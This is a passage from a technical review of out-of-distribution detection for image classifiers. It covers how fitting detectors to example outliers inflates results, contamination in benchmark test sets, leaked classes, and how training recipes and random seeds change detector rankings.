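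A linear rule fitted to the first dataset points along (1, 2, 0, 0), so it mostly measures what is peculiar to that dataset. The two groups' average scores are √5 = 2.24 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of Φ(2.24/√2) = 0.94. New images from the same dataset have the same shift, so testing on them gives the same AUROC. A rule fitted to the other two datasets points along their average shift, (1, 0, 1, 1). This overlaps with the first dataset's shift only in the first coordinate, so the separation on that dataset drops to 1/√3 = 0.58 and the AUROC to 0.66. Training on more outlier datasets would average out their peculiarities, but the AUROC could never rise above 0.76, because the shared direction separates the groups by only 1 standard deviation.

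In general, the separation lost is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ),

where Δ is the test dataset's shift from the ordinary data, with its length adjusted for covariance, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other datasets. In the example this is 2.24 × (1 − 0.26) = 1.66. The formula assumes a linear score and equal covariances, but it held up well on real networks. Across 274 combinations of network and input to the fit, Lee and Kang found a rank correlation of 0.973 between the predicted loss and the measured one. A designer with several outlier datasets can therefore estimate the inflation before running the second test.

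Their controls show that this is not ordinary overfitting. When they kept the same 13 scores but enlarged the fit from 13 parameters to about 540,000, the AUROC on new datasets fell only from 0.902 to 0.898. It depended much more on whether the fit could use the identity of the class that an image resembled.

To test the effect of knowing which class each distance belongs to, they fitted a linear rule to an image's distances from all the class centres, once in a fixed class order and once sorted from smallest to largest. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each one belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points of AUROC for the unsorted list and 3.1 for the sorted one, and on CIFAR-100 it was 16.8 and 6.8. The unsorted list had the larger inflation on all 17 networks. For example, one outlier dataset might show wolves, which lie fairly near the "dog" centre, and another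 might show vans, which lie fairly near "truck". A rule fitted to the wolves' unsorted distances can end up flagging anything at a middling distance from "dog", which doesn't help it detect vans. Sorting makes the lists for wolves and vans look alike, since both are at a middling distance from one class.

The second control compared the 13 scores with 13 random directions in feature space, which can also reveal class identity. On ImageNet, the inflation was 1.9 points for the scores and 10.9 for the random directions. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.8 and 20.4, respectively.

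A detector with high inflation can still be the better one. On ImageNet, the unsorted distances still had an AUROC of 0.901 on new datasets, while the sorted ones had 0.889. Inflation measures how misleading the first test is, so a designer choosing between detectors should compare their results on new datasets.

### Tuning a single constant

Many published detectors contain a constant that their designers chose using example outliers. OpenOOD designates a validation dataset for this purpose. Lee and Kang tested the practice on a score equal to the smallest class distance minus a multiple of the variance of the class distances. When they chose the multiplier on the designated dataset, the average inflation was 0.02 points or less on both benchmarks. A single multiplier only changes the balance between two quantities, so it can encode little that is specific to a dataset.

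The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because each designated dataset is also one of the test datasets. The inflation also depends on which dataset the designer uses to choose the constant. When Lee and Kang chose it on the dataset used for the test, the inflation was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. Tuning was safe but not very useful, since it raised the AUROC only from 0.891 to 0.894 on ImageNet and brought no gain on CIFAR-100.

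### An earlier test with three datasets

Shafaei and colleagues warned in 2018 that testing with two datasets gives overly optimistic results. They proposed using three datasets, one of ordinary data, one of outliers for fitting the detector, and one of different outliers for testing it. They ran every method on 308 such combinations, with equal numbers of ordinary and outlier images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. A network trained directly to separate ordinary images from outliers was almost perfect on the two datasets it had trained on, but its average accuracy on the third was 68%. Testing with two datasets overestimated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers.

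That test was harsher than Lee and Kang's because each detector trained on only one outlier dataset. With the unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, Lee and Kang found that the AUROC on a new dataset rose from 0.670 with one outlier dataset used for fitting to 0.761 with five. It was still rising at five, the most their benchmark allowed, so this experiment doesn't show where it would level off.

### Does an "unknown" class work?

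Shafaei and colleagues doubted that a classifier could learn a reliable "none of these" class, because a designer would have to decide whether the class covers every possible image or only natural ones, and then represent it with a finite sample. Li and colleagues added such a class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers. The added class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ordinary classes. They concluded that an added class works only when the training outliers are very similar to the unusual inputs that arrive in use.

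Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, got a very different result with a classifier that sorts photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. The example outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, and the tests used pictures of cars, textures and flowers from datasets not used in training. The table shows the AUROC on each test and the accuracy on leaves, averaged over the five classes.

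| Method | Uses outliers? | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 93.4% |
| Energy, no retraining | No | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 94.2% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 93.6% |
| Energy with outlier training | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 92.3% |
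| Added class | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 94.4% |

The added class worked almost perfectly on datasets it had never seen, so Li and colleagues' conclusion is too general. The results probably differ in part because ImageNet-O is much more varied than a set of cups and skyscrapers. It probably also matters that apple leaves are a narrow category, which a varied set of outliers can surround on most sides.

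But the network may have learned to recognize photographs from the orchard collection rather than apple leaves. It would then detect cars and flowers from other collections just as well, but would miss a new disease photographed in the same orchard. Shah's tests included no such disease, though a grower would probably care more about one than about cars.

### What outlier exposure gains and costs

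In Shah's measurements, outlier exposure greatly improved on MSP without reducing accuracy on leaves, and training with the energy penalty worked even better. Using the energy score without retraining did not improve on MSP, so the gain came from the outliers rather than the choice of score. The MSP baseline on flowers is 0.58 in Shah's text but 0.415 in the results table, so the gain on flowers may be smaller than the table suggests.

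A designer can get some of this improvement without outliers. Giving each class its own yes-or-no output, so that the class probabilities no longer have to sum to one, raised the AUROC on flowers to 0.794, nearly as high as with outlier exposure. Shafaei and colleagues found that separate outputs made detection worse on average, but any comparison should still include them.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. At a working threshold, the gain can be much smaller on inputs that resemble the training data. For Shah's leaf classifier, outlier exposure lowered the FPR@95 from 100% to 55% on cars, but only from 100% to 85% on flowers, which look more like leaves.

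Variety in the outliers seems to matter more than their number. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) describes a detector trained on street scenes with artificial objects painted in. Training with a quarter of the painted objects gave most of the benefit, with no measurable loss of performance on ordinary objects. Using fewer kinds of objects reduced detection, which the paper attributes to lower variety and not to the loss of objects that also appear in the tests.

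Variety in the outliers isn't enough by itself. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as ordinary images and 800 others as outliers, so a network could not separate the two groups by recognizing which dataset an image came from. Standard outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.858 and an FPR@95 of 69%. The paper's own variant lowered the FPR@95 to 64% but also lowered the AUROC to 0.808.

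The main drawback is lower accuracy on familiar objects seen under new conditions, known as covariate shift. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without outlier exposure, then tested both on STL-10, CINIC-10 and a version of CIFAR-10 corrupted with effects such as blur, snow and fog. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these shifted images by more than 10%. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, which did not happen with Shah's leaves.

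Some loss of accuracy is understandable, because a network trained to be unsure about a large set of varied pictures may also become unsure about a foggy picture of a dog. The choice of outliers may also have contributed. STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, as do the outliers in this experiment, so the network may have learned to be unsure about images from that source. This can't explain the loss on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An operator who wants a blurry dog labelled correctly could end up with better outlier detection but less accurate labels. Shah did not test accuracy under covariate shift, so the result for leaves doesn't show whether a narrower task avoids this loss.

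Training can also become unstable. Shah found that training from scratch with outlier exposure did not converge reliably on about 10,000 images. A large β combined with a high learning rate also pushed the network towards equal class probabilities, even on ordinary leaves. Starting from a finished classifier with a low learning rate solved this.

Outliers can also come from the system's own traffic, where they should resemble what the detector will face. The WOODS method trains on an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and unusual inputs. It flags as much of the mixture as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate on known ordinary inputs, and the classification loss, below fixed limits. In Shah's test it did better than MSP but worse than outlier exposure. But Shah built the mixture from leaf and ImageNet-O pictures, so the test couldn't measure the advantage of using real traffic.

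### Fitting with outliers and reporting the result

A designer who wants to use outliers can find out what they add as follows:

1. Measure a detector that uses no outliers on the same network. If retraining is possible, include a network with a separate output for each class.
2. Collect outliers from several sources. Take some from the same collection or camera as the ordinary data, so that the source alone doesn't give them away, and remove any that show ordinary objects. Treat datasets that share a source as one.
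3. Leave out one source at a time and fit the detector on the others. Make every choice on those others, including β, the learning rate and when to stop training. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which takes the training outliers from a different group of datasets than the whole group used for testing.
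4. Report the AUROC and the miss rate for each left-out source, with the worst result as well as the average. Put the results of the detector without outliers beside them. If the report also includes a figure for new images from familiar sources, label it as such.
5. Report the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs and under covariate shift, before and after training with outliers.
6. Use the outliers only if they improve detection on the left-out sources at an acceptable cost in accuracy. The final detector can then train on every source, but the results from step 4 remain the best estimate of how it will do on a new one.

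Under these rules, a designer would reject the linear fit on features for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, where it beat the unfitted score on all 11 networks, the designer could accept it and report an AUROC of 0.917 instead of 0.989.

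## Building a test set that measures detection

Holding out a source of outliers when fitting the detector gives a fair test only if the images from that source really are unusual, and in a way the operator cares about. Many standard test sets fail one of these conditions, which can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

### Unusual images that contain familiar objects

Most test sets for ImageNet detectors come from other image collections, on the assumption that nothing in them belongs to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked this by looking through 400 random images from each of the common sets. The second column of the table gives the share that contained an ImageNet object, excluding unclear cases. The other two columns give the lowest FPR@95 among 21 post-hoc detectors on each full set and on the sample that remained after Bitterwolf's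 group removed images containing ImageNet objects. Those results come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, in which Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues ran the detectors on EVA-02, a large vision transformer.

| Test set | Images with an ImageNet object | Miss rate, full set | Miss rate, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
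| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Some of this contamination is visible in the labels. Places includes hayfields, for instance, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. The rest is incidental, as when a picture of a table knife also shows a plate, another ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set without checking the images by hand, because an automatic filter would itself have to be the kind of strong detector that the test set is meant to identify.

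Contamination lowers the scores of good detectors most. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat outside ImageNet's classes, with oranges, which are an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as a miss. The weaker ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it got credit for detecting the bat.

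If a share c of the test images contains familiar objects, the measured miss rate is

(1 − c)m + ca,

where m is the miss rate on the truly unusual images and a is the share of contaminated images that the detector accepts. Suppose half the images are contaminated (the other numbers here are also invented). A strong detector with m = 10% and a = 90% appears to miss 50%, while a weak one with m = 30% and a = 50% appears to miss only 40%. On Species, a detector that caught every truly unusual image but accepted 95% of the contaminated ones would have a measured miss rate of 54%.

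Across all eleven sets, the average miss rate falls from 22.6% to 12.2% with cleaning. The comparison is inexact because the cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images, Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best detector separately for each sample, and discarding unclear images may have removed some of the hardest ones. But the drop on SSB-easy is more than ten times the standard error of the cleaned miss rate, so chance can't explain it. Cleaning can also change how detectors compare. For one vision transformer on Species, it lowered the miss rate by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score.

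Some of the errors reported in earlier sections may be correct answers, because some of the test images contain ImageNet objects. Li and colleagues found that logit scores did little better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures, but many of those pictures show zebras, an ImageNet class. Likewise, a fifth of the images in ImageNet-O contain ImageNet objects, so some of the confident mistakes that its compilers collected may have been correct.

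Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses to remind them what to look for, and dropped any that were ambiguous. They also interpreted ImageNet's labels broadly. For example, they ruled out the Sumatran orangutan because the ImageNet label includes the word "orangutan", even though the scientific name in the label refers only to the Bornean species.

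The ordinary images can have the same fault. If some of them contain no ImageNet object, each one that a detector correctly flags counts as a false alarm. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed 655 such images from their ordinary set, or 1.3% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If they had been left in, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images would flag the other 5%, and with a perfect detector, about a quarter of those flagged would be these images.

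### A new object in a new style

Even if the unusual images in a test set contain no familiar objects, a detector can identify them by photographic style rather than content. For example, the ordinary images might be snapshots and the unusual ones close-ups of fabric. Fitting a detector to one outlier dataset encourages it to rely on style, but a detector that has never seen an outlier can do so too.

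In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the two effects by taking new objects from ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset that ImageNet comes from. They removed every ImageNet class, along with broader and narrower categories such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream". They then spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's by eye (a viola looks too much like a violin) and six more hours reviewing the images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It has no classes of living things, because the word hierarchy behind ImageNet classifies them inconsistently, so it can't be used to test how well a detector detects new species.

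On this set, the advantage of newer scores over MSP nearly disappeared. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O also contains new objects, but its photographs come from a different source.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 |

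Even the largest logit's small gain comes from how it scores the classifier's mistakes, not from detecting new objects. Yang and colleagues found that it ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost exactly as MSP did, but ranked ordinary images that the classifier got wrong as more ordinary. This reduces false alarms, which helps if the only goal is to find new classes, but an operator who also wants warning of the classifier's mistakes would be worse off.

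They also tested the effect of style directly by comparing photographs of new objects with unfamiliar renditions of familiar objects, such as paintings and toys, after matching the two groups by distance from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network. Energy, ViM and a third score, ReAct, detected the renditions more easily than the new objects. When detectors had to rank new objects as more unusual than sketches of familiar objects, the AUROC was 0.464 for MSP, 0.318 for ViM and 0.263 for nearest-neighbour distance. All three are below chance, which means the detectors usually ranked the sketches as more unusual.

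Zooming in on a photograph can be enough to change a detector's score. ViM rated one photograph of an ostrich as more ordinary than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in, ViM rated it as more ordinary than only 62% of them, although the classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence.

Their most revealing check used networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so no image is familiar to it, and a detector that measures familiarity should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The detectors were close to 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred images more often than ordinary ones and noisy images less often. A test that mixes new objects with blur would therefore raise some detectors' scores for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Designers can easily run this check on their own test sets.

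However, the conclusion that newer scores bring no practical benefit is too broad. All 13 networks were trained only on ImageNet. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used a transformer with wider pretraining, several feature-based scores clearly beat MSP on NINCO.

### A training class treated as unusual

An operator with only one dataset can use one of its classes as the unusual data, as long as neither the classifier nor the detector was built using examples of that class. Balachandran found a test on scanned documents that didn't meet this condition. It treated memos as unusual, but the classifier had been trained to recognize memos, and the detector's ordinary data included them.

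The detector applied a Mahalanobis score to the same 77-number summary that Balachandran gave the oracle. Its AUROC was 0.326, far worse than guessing. After Balachandran retrained the classifier without memos and refitted the detector, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. Balachandran also tested the original classifier on advertisements, which it had never seen, instead of memos, and the AUROC was 0.936.

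A detector can score below 0.5 here because the leaked class may be more typical than the average ordinary input. Suppose a detector fitted to N(0, 1) scores inputs by their distance from zero, and the leaked class follows N(0, 0.25), which has half the standard deviation. The AUROC is then (2/π) arctan(0.5) = 0.295. The detector is working correctly, since it gives lower scores to more typical inputs.

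Balachandran turned this contradiction into a diagnostic test that needs no retraining of the network:

1. Train a linear classifier on labelled features to separate the supposedly unusual class from the ordinary data.
2. Fit Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors to the ordinary data alone, and take the better AUROC.
3. Suspect a leak if the first AUROC is at least 0.95 and the second is below 0.65.

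During training, the network learns to separate a leaked class from the others, so a classifier with labels should identify that class easily, while a detector should not flag it as unusual. A class that is new but hard to detect is usually hard for the classifier too. This was true of the discussion group about Apple computers described earlier, and the test correctly did not flag it as a possible leak.

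Balachandran validated the test on 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean cases, using two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test caught 18 of the 20 leaks (90% sensitivity) and cleared 31 of the 32 clean cases (97% specificity). Both missed leaks involved the "cat" class of CIFAR-10. The one false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network shown CIFAR-10, and those two datasets are hard to tell apart. All 52 cases rely on only four trained networks, so the rates are less certain than they would be with 52 independent cases.

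A more reliable test than the fixed cut-offs is to remove the suspect class from the detector's ordinary data, refit the detector and check whether its AUROC jumps. In the 20 matched pairs, the best detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the leak, and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. This test worked on the network's ordinary features but not on the 77-number summary, where three of five clean controls were still wrongly flagged as leaks. Even with ordinary features, it caught the original memo leak in only two of five runs.

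Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairs of ordinary and unusual image datasets. The test flagged one, the same hard CIFAR pair, but found no real leak. This is reassuring but not surprising, because each pair combines separate datasets, which makes the mistake unlikely. The risk is greater when someone builds a test by splitting up their own classes.

The audit also shows that a detector can pass the test while relying mostly on the source of the images. In one pair, STL-10 counts as out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 network, although nine of the ten classes are the same. The best detectors on the two architectures had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77, and both passed. There was hardly any new content to detect, so they must mostly have been responding to the source.

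Detectors can score below chance even when a class is held out properly. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class of three image datasets in turn and fitted detectors to the others, using either raw pixels or codes from a variational autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, between 43% and 50% of the results were below chance, because many held-out images lay in the middle of the ordinary ones. Reversing the score would help with some classes and hurt with others, and the designer doesn't know which kind will appear. They recommend first checking what share of each image's nearest neighbours belong to a different class. That share was about 24% on a clothing dataset, where detection was fairly stable, and 76% or more on CIFAR-10. The check finds overlap between classes but doesn't find leaks. When Balachandran tried it on the 52 cases, it separated leaked from clean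 ones no better than chance.

### How near cases compare with far ones

Contamination might also explain why near images seem harder to detect than far ones. Shin and Kim took their near images from SSB-hard and NINCO, and 42% of SSB-hard images contain ImageNet objects. Mahalanobis++ missed 66% of near images and 25% of far ones on ViT-B/16, 69% and 20% on ResNet-50, and 68% and 25% on Swin-T, another transformer.

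With EVA-02, the best detectors missed an average of 25.0% of near images and 9.4% of far ones on the full versions of the same five collections. With cleaned samples, and NINCO unchanged, the averages were 20.5% and 4.8%. The gap is about 16 points both times, so near images really are harder.

An average over near images still hides large differences between classes. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests on NINCO, a transformer with the Mahalanobis score had the best average but missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often take for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they take for bagels. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for the fur seals, identified 92% of them correctly, so they can be recognized. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the results for every class as well as the mean.

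Inputs far from the training data can also be hard to detect. The same group made 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey, and counted a detector as failing a set if it missed more than 10% of the images. With ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score missed every black, white and grey image, while MSP caught them all. A covered or broken camera could produce such images, so they are worth adding to any test set.

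### A hard test from ImageNet's own mistakes

The search for Fi-ImageNet-1k's images began with *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which re-annotated all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The annotators left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as containing no ImageNet object and the rest as uncertain.

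Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these images independently. The annotators could consult a description by the language model GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that looked most similar, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. A third annotator joined to settle disagreements, and they discarded any image on which the three still disagreed.

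They confirmed 655 images as unusual, found a familiar object in 962 and could not decide on 980. Of the 474 images that the first team had marked as containing no ImageNet object, 197 did contain one. The 655 images cover 522 classes, and more than half show something very close to the original label, such as a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Others are further from their label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

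The table gives the FPR@95 of the best of the 21 detectors for each network and test set.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% | 38.4% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The 64.4% is the lowest miss rate for any classifier trained on ImageNet labels, including 22 more that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried. It comes from a relative version of Mahalanobis++, which compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole. With 655 images, the margin of error is just under 4 points, so the order of the top detectors is uncertain, but the difference from NINCO is far too large to be explained by sampling error. Going from ResNet-50 to EVA-02 cut the miss rate by more than two-thirds on NINCO but by less than a fifth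 on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, stating that no configuration got below 51%. That result comes from a different kind of system, SigLIP2-g, which matches images to text and needs no training on ImageNet. Its detector, NegLabel, compares each image with the names of the ordinary classes and with a list of names for things outside them. The score is

S(x) = N / (P + N),

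where P adds up the image's similarities to the ordinary names and N its similarities to the outside names, after an exponential that emphasizes close matches. GPT-5.4 supplied the outside names by listing 20 things that are easy to confuse with each class, such as "ticket kiosk" for "cash machine". This gave a miss rate of 51.3%, or 51.2% with general dictionary words added.

Unlike the 21 others, the detector was therefore given guesses about which unusual objects might appear. Rozumnyi and colleagues also chose 20 names per class after comparing different numbers on the same 655 images, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. When they supplied the true names of the 522 unusual classes, the miss rate fell to 6.0%. No operator could have that list in advance, but the result shows that the model's features can separate most of these images from the ordinary ones.

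### Whether a deployed detector meets such images

Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k had already fooled the people who checked ImageNet's labels, so the set is a sample of the most convincing lookalikes, not of unusual images in general. Such lookalikes may be common in a wildlife survey that has to detect unknown species resembling known ones, but if the problem is a camera that sometimes points at the wrong thing, most of the unusual images will be easier to detect.

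It is also debatable whether these images are out-of-distribution. All 655 come from the same collection process as the training images, so they are ordinary if "ordinary" means "from the same source". They are unusual only in that none of the classifier's labels is correct for them. The training set may contain similar mistakes, in which case the network has learned to accept such images. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set, so nobody knows how large this effect is. Under either definition, accepting a tuba as a French horn is still an error for an operator who needs correct labels.

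A detector chosen only for its result on the hard set may also do worse on other images. Averaged over eight image-and-text models, using the GPT-5.4 names cut the miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k to 58.6%, from 74.6% with dictionary words. On iNaturalist plants, the models missed 40.4% with the GPT-5.4 names and 1.2% with dictionary words. The GPT-5.4 names are of close lookalikes, which are little help in detecting an image that resembles nothing on the list.

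Easy sets can be just as unrepresentative. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces 3.1 million images from industrial sorting, argues that the standard sets don't reproduce real industrial conditions. Bitterwolf and colleagues doubt that a single "true" distribution of unusual inputs exists, because no one can draw a random sample of everything that might turn up.

An operator can calculate the overall miss rate for a given mix of harder and easier inputs. With EVA-02, the best detector misses 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k and 12.2% of the pooled cleaned samples. If one unusual input in ten is as hard as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k and the rest are like the cleaned samples, the overall miss rate is about 17.5%. If half are that hard, it is 38.6%. To estimate the proportion of hard inputs for a particular system, people have to examine a random sample of its inputs, including those the detector accepted,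 because it will have accepted most of the hardest cases.

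## Checking whether a good result carries over

A published result shows how well a detector performed on particular trained networks and test sets. An operator's network usually has a different training recipe, different data or both, so a detector that ranked first in the paper may rank last on that network.

### How the training recipe changes detection

Krumpl and colleagues isolated the effect of the training recipe by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but each with a different recipe. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network, using eight test sets that ranged from close lookalikes of ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and plain artificial images.

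Above the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, which labels 76.19% of ImageNet images correctly, a classifier's accuracy is almost no help in predicting how well detection will work. Many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier supports better detection. Up to 76.19%, AUROC did tend to rise with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks in this range had trained on images altered to fool them, so the rise may reflect that kind of training more than accuracy itself. From 76.19% upwards, the correlation was −0.082. Its square is 0.007, so accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the AUROC ranks. The correlation is statistically significant only because the calculation pools thousands of results from the same 56 networks.

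The recipe itself matters a great deal. The table gives averages over all detectors and test sets.

| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.63% | 0.897 | 41% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 0.841 | 53% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 | 59% |
| timm A2 | 79.86% | 0.867 | 55% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 | 63% |

Classifiers trained with AugMix and MixUp are almost equally accurate, but detectors miss 12 percentage points more of the unusual images when the classifier was trained with MixUp. AugMix distorts a training image and keeps its label, while MixUp blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. TorchVision 2 uses MixUp and CutMix, along with label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes.

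The mixed labels probably explain part of the damage. With an ordinary label, the training loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows, without limit. If MixUp blends 70% of a dog with 30% of a cat, the loss is lowest when the dog logit leads the cat logit by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a larger lead raises it. Label smoothing has a similar effect on every image. If it spreads 10% of the weight over 1,000 classes, the best lead is about 9.1. As a result, ordinary images can no longer stand out from unusual ones by having very large logits.

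Krumpl and colleagues found that the features varied less, became shorter and were more often close to zero as training moved from the standard recipe through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. With iNaturalist as the unusual data, the FPR@95 of the largest-logit score rose from 31% with the standard recipe to 58% with MixUp, 71% with CutMix and 78% with TorchVision 2. For ReAct, which clips large feature values before computing the energy, the figures were 17%, 40%, 59% and 89%, in the same order. ReAct relies on ordinary images activating the features steadily and unusual images activating them more weakly and erratically. This pattern faded as the recipes became more aggressive.

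Distances suffer less. If a recipe simply halved every feature, all nearest-neighbour distances would halve too, and the ranking of inputs would stay the same. The real squeeze is uneven, but several detectors based on distances or feature statistics did hold up:

- nearest-neighbour distance
- relative Mahalanobis
- fDBD, which uses the distance from an input's features to the classifier's decision boundaries
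- GRAM, which checks whether activations in several layers occur together as they did in training

Average AUROC fell by only 1.7 points for GRAM and 2.2 for fDBD compared with the standard network. A smaller check on four vision transformers showed the same pattern. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also supports this pattern. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best detector or within 2.3 points of the best on all eight classifiers, and scores that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group.

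Yet SCALE, which reshapes activations, had the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, against 6.54 for GRAM. SCALE does very well with some recipes and poorly with others, and an operator has only one recipe. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of detector alone accounted for 7%.

### Rankings that depend on chance

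In 2021, *No True State-of-the-Art?* had already found that detector rankings were unstable. It compared detectors on 16 pairs of ordinary and unusual image datasets, and no detector beat any other on all 16. The Mahalanobis score did better than ODIN, a refinement of MSP, on 12 pairs, but on only 3 when the classifier and detector had a tenth of the training data. The likely reason is that the Mahalanobis score requires estimating a covariance matrix from that data. For the 512 features of the network used, the matrix has about 131,000 separate entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 images.

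The same paper used two invented datasets to show that the positions of the points alone can reverse which detector does better. In the first, the unusual points lie far from the ordinary points and from the boundary between the classes, so the classifier is very confident about them. A distance score has an AUROC of 1 and MSP has an AUROC of 0. In the second, the unusual points lie near the boundary, next to a few stray ordinary points, and MSP has an AUROC of 1 while the distance score has 0.325.

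The random seed that sets a network's initial weights can change the result even when the datasets and the recipe are fixed. For *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski trained the same image classifier with ten seeds and a news classifier built on the language model BERT with eight. Accuracy varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points for the image classifier and 0.11 for the news classifier. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC across seeds.

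| Score | CIFAR-10 and house numbers | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | News, with one topic held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Energy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

On house numbers, nearest-neighbour distance ranked anywhere from first to last of seven detectors, depending on the random seed. Drawing a different 10,000 house-number images changed the AUROC by only about 0.01. Szyc's group suggests that training fixes the boundaries between classes but only loosely constrains the shape of each class's features, which distance scores depend on. This fits the image results. For the news classifier, however, the scores computed from logits were the unstable ones, so neither type of score is stable in general.

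These results weaken the advice to prefer distance scores. Krumpl and colleagues had one network for each recipe, so they could not separate the effect of the recipe from that of the seed. The two studies do agree about MixUp. When Szyc and colleagues trained an image classifier with MixUp and tested on house numbers, energy had an AUROC of 0.291, while Mahalanobis had 0.893 and MSP 0.886.

### Medical images

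In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on cell microscopy, surgical video and brain scans. They concluded that choosing a detector by its rank on everyday photographs would probably give poor results on medical images.

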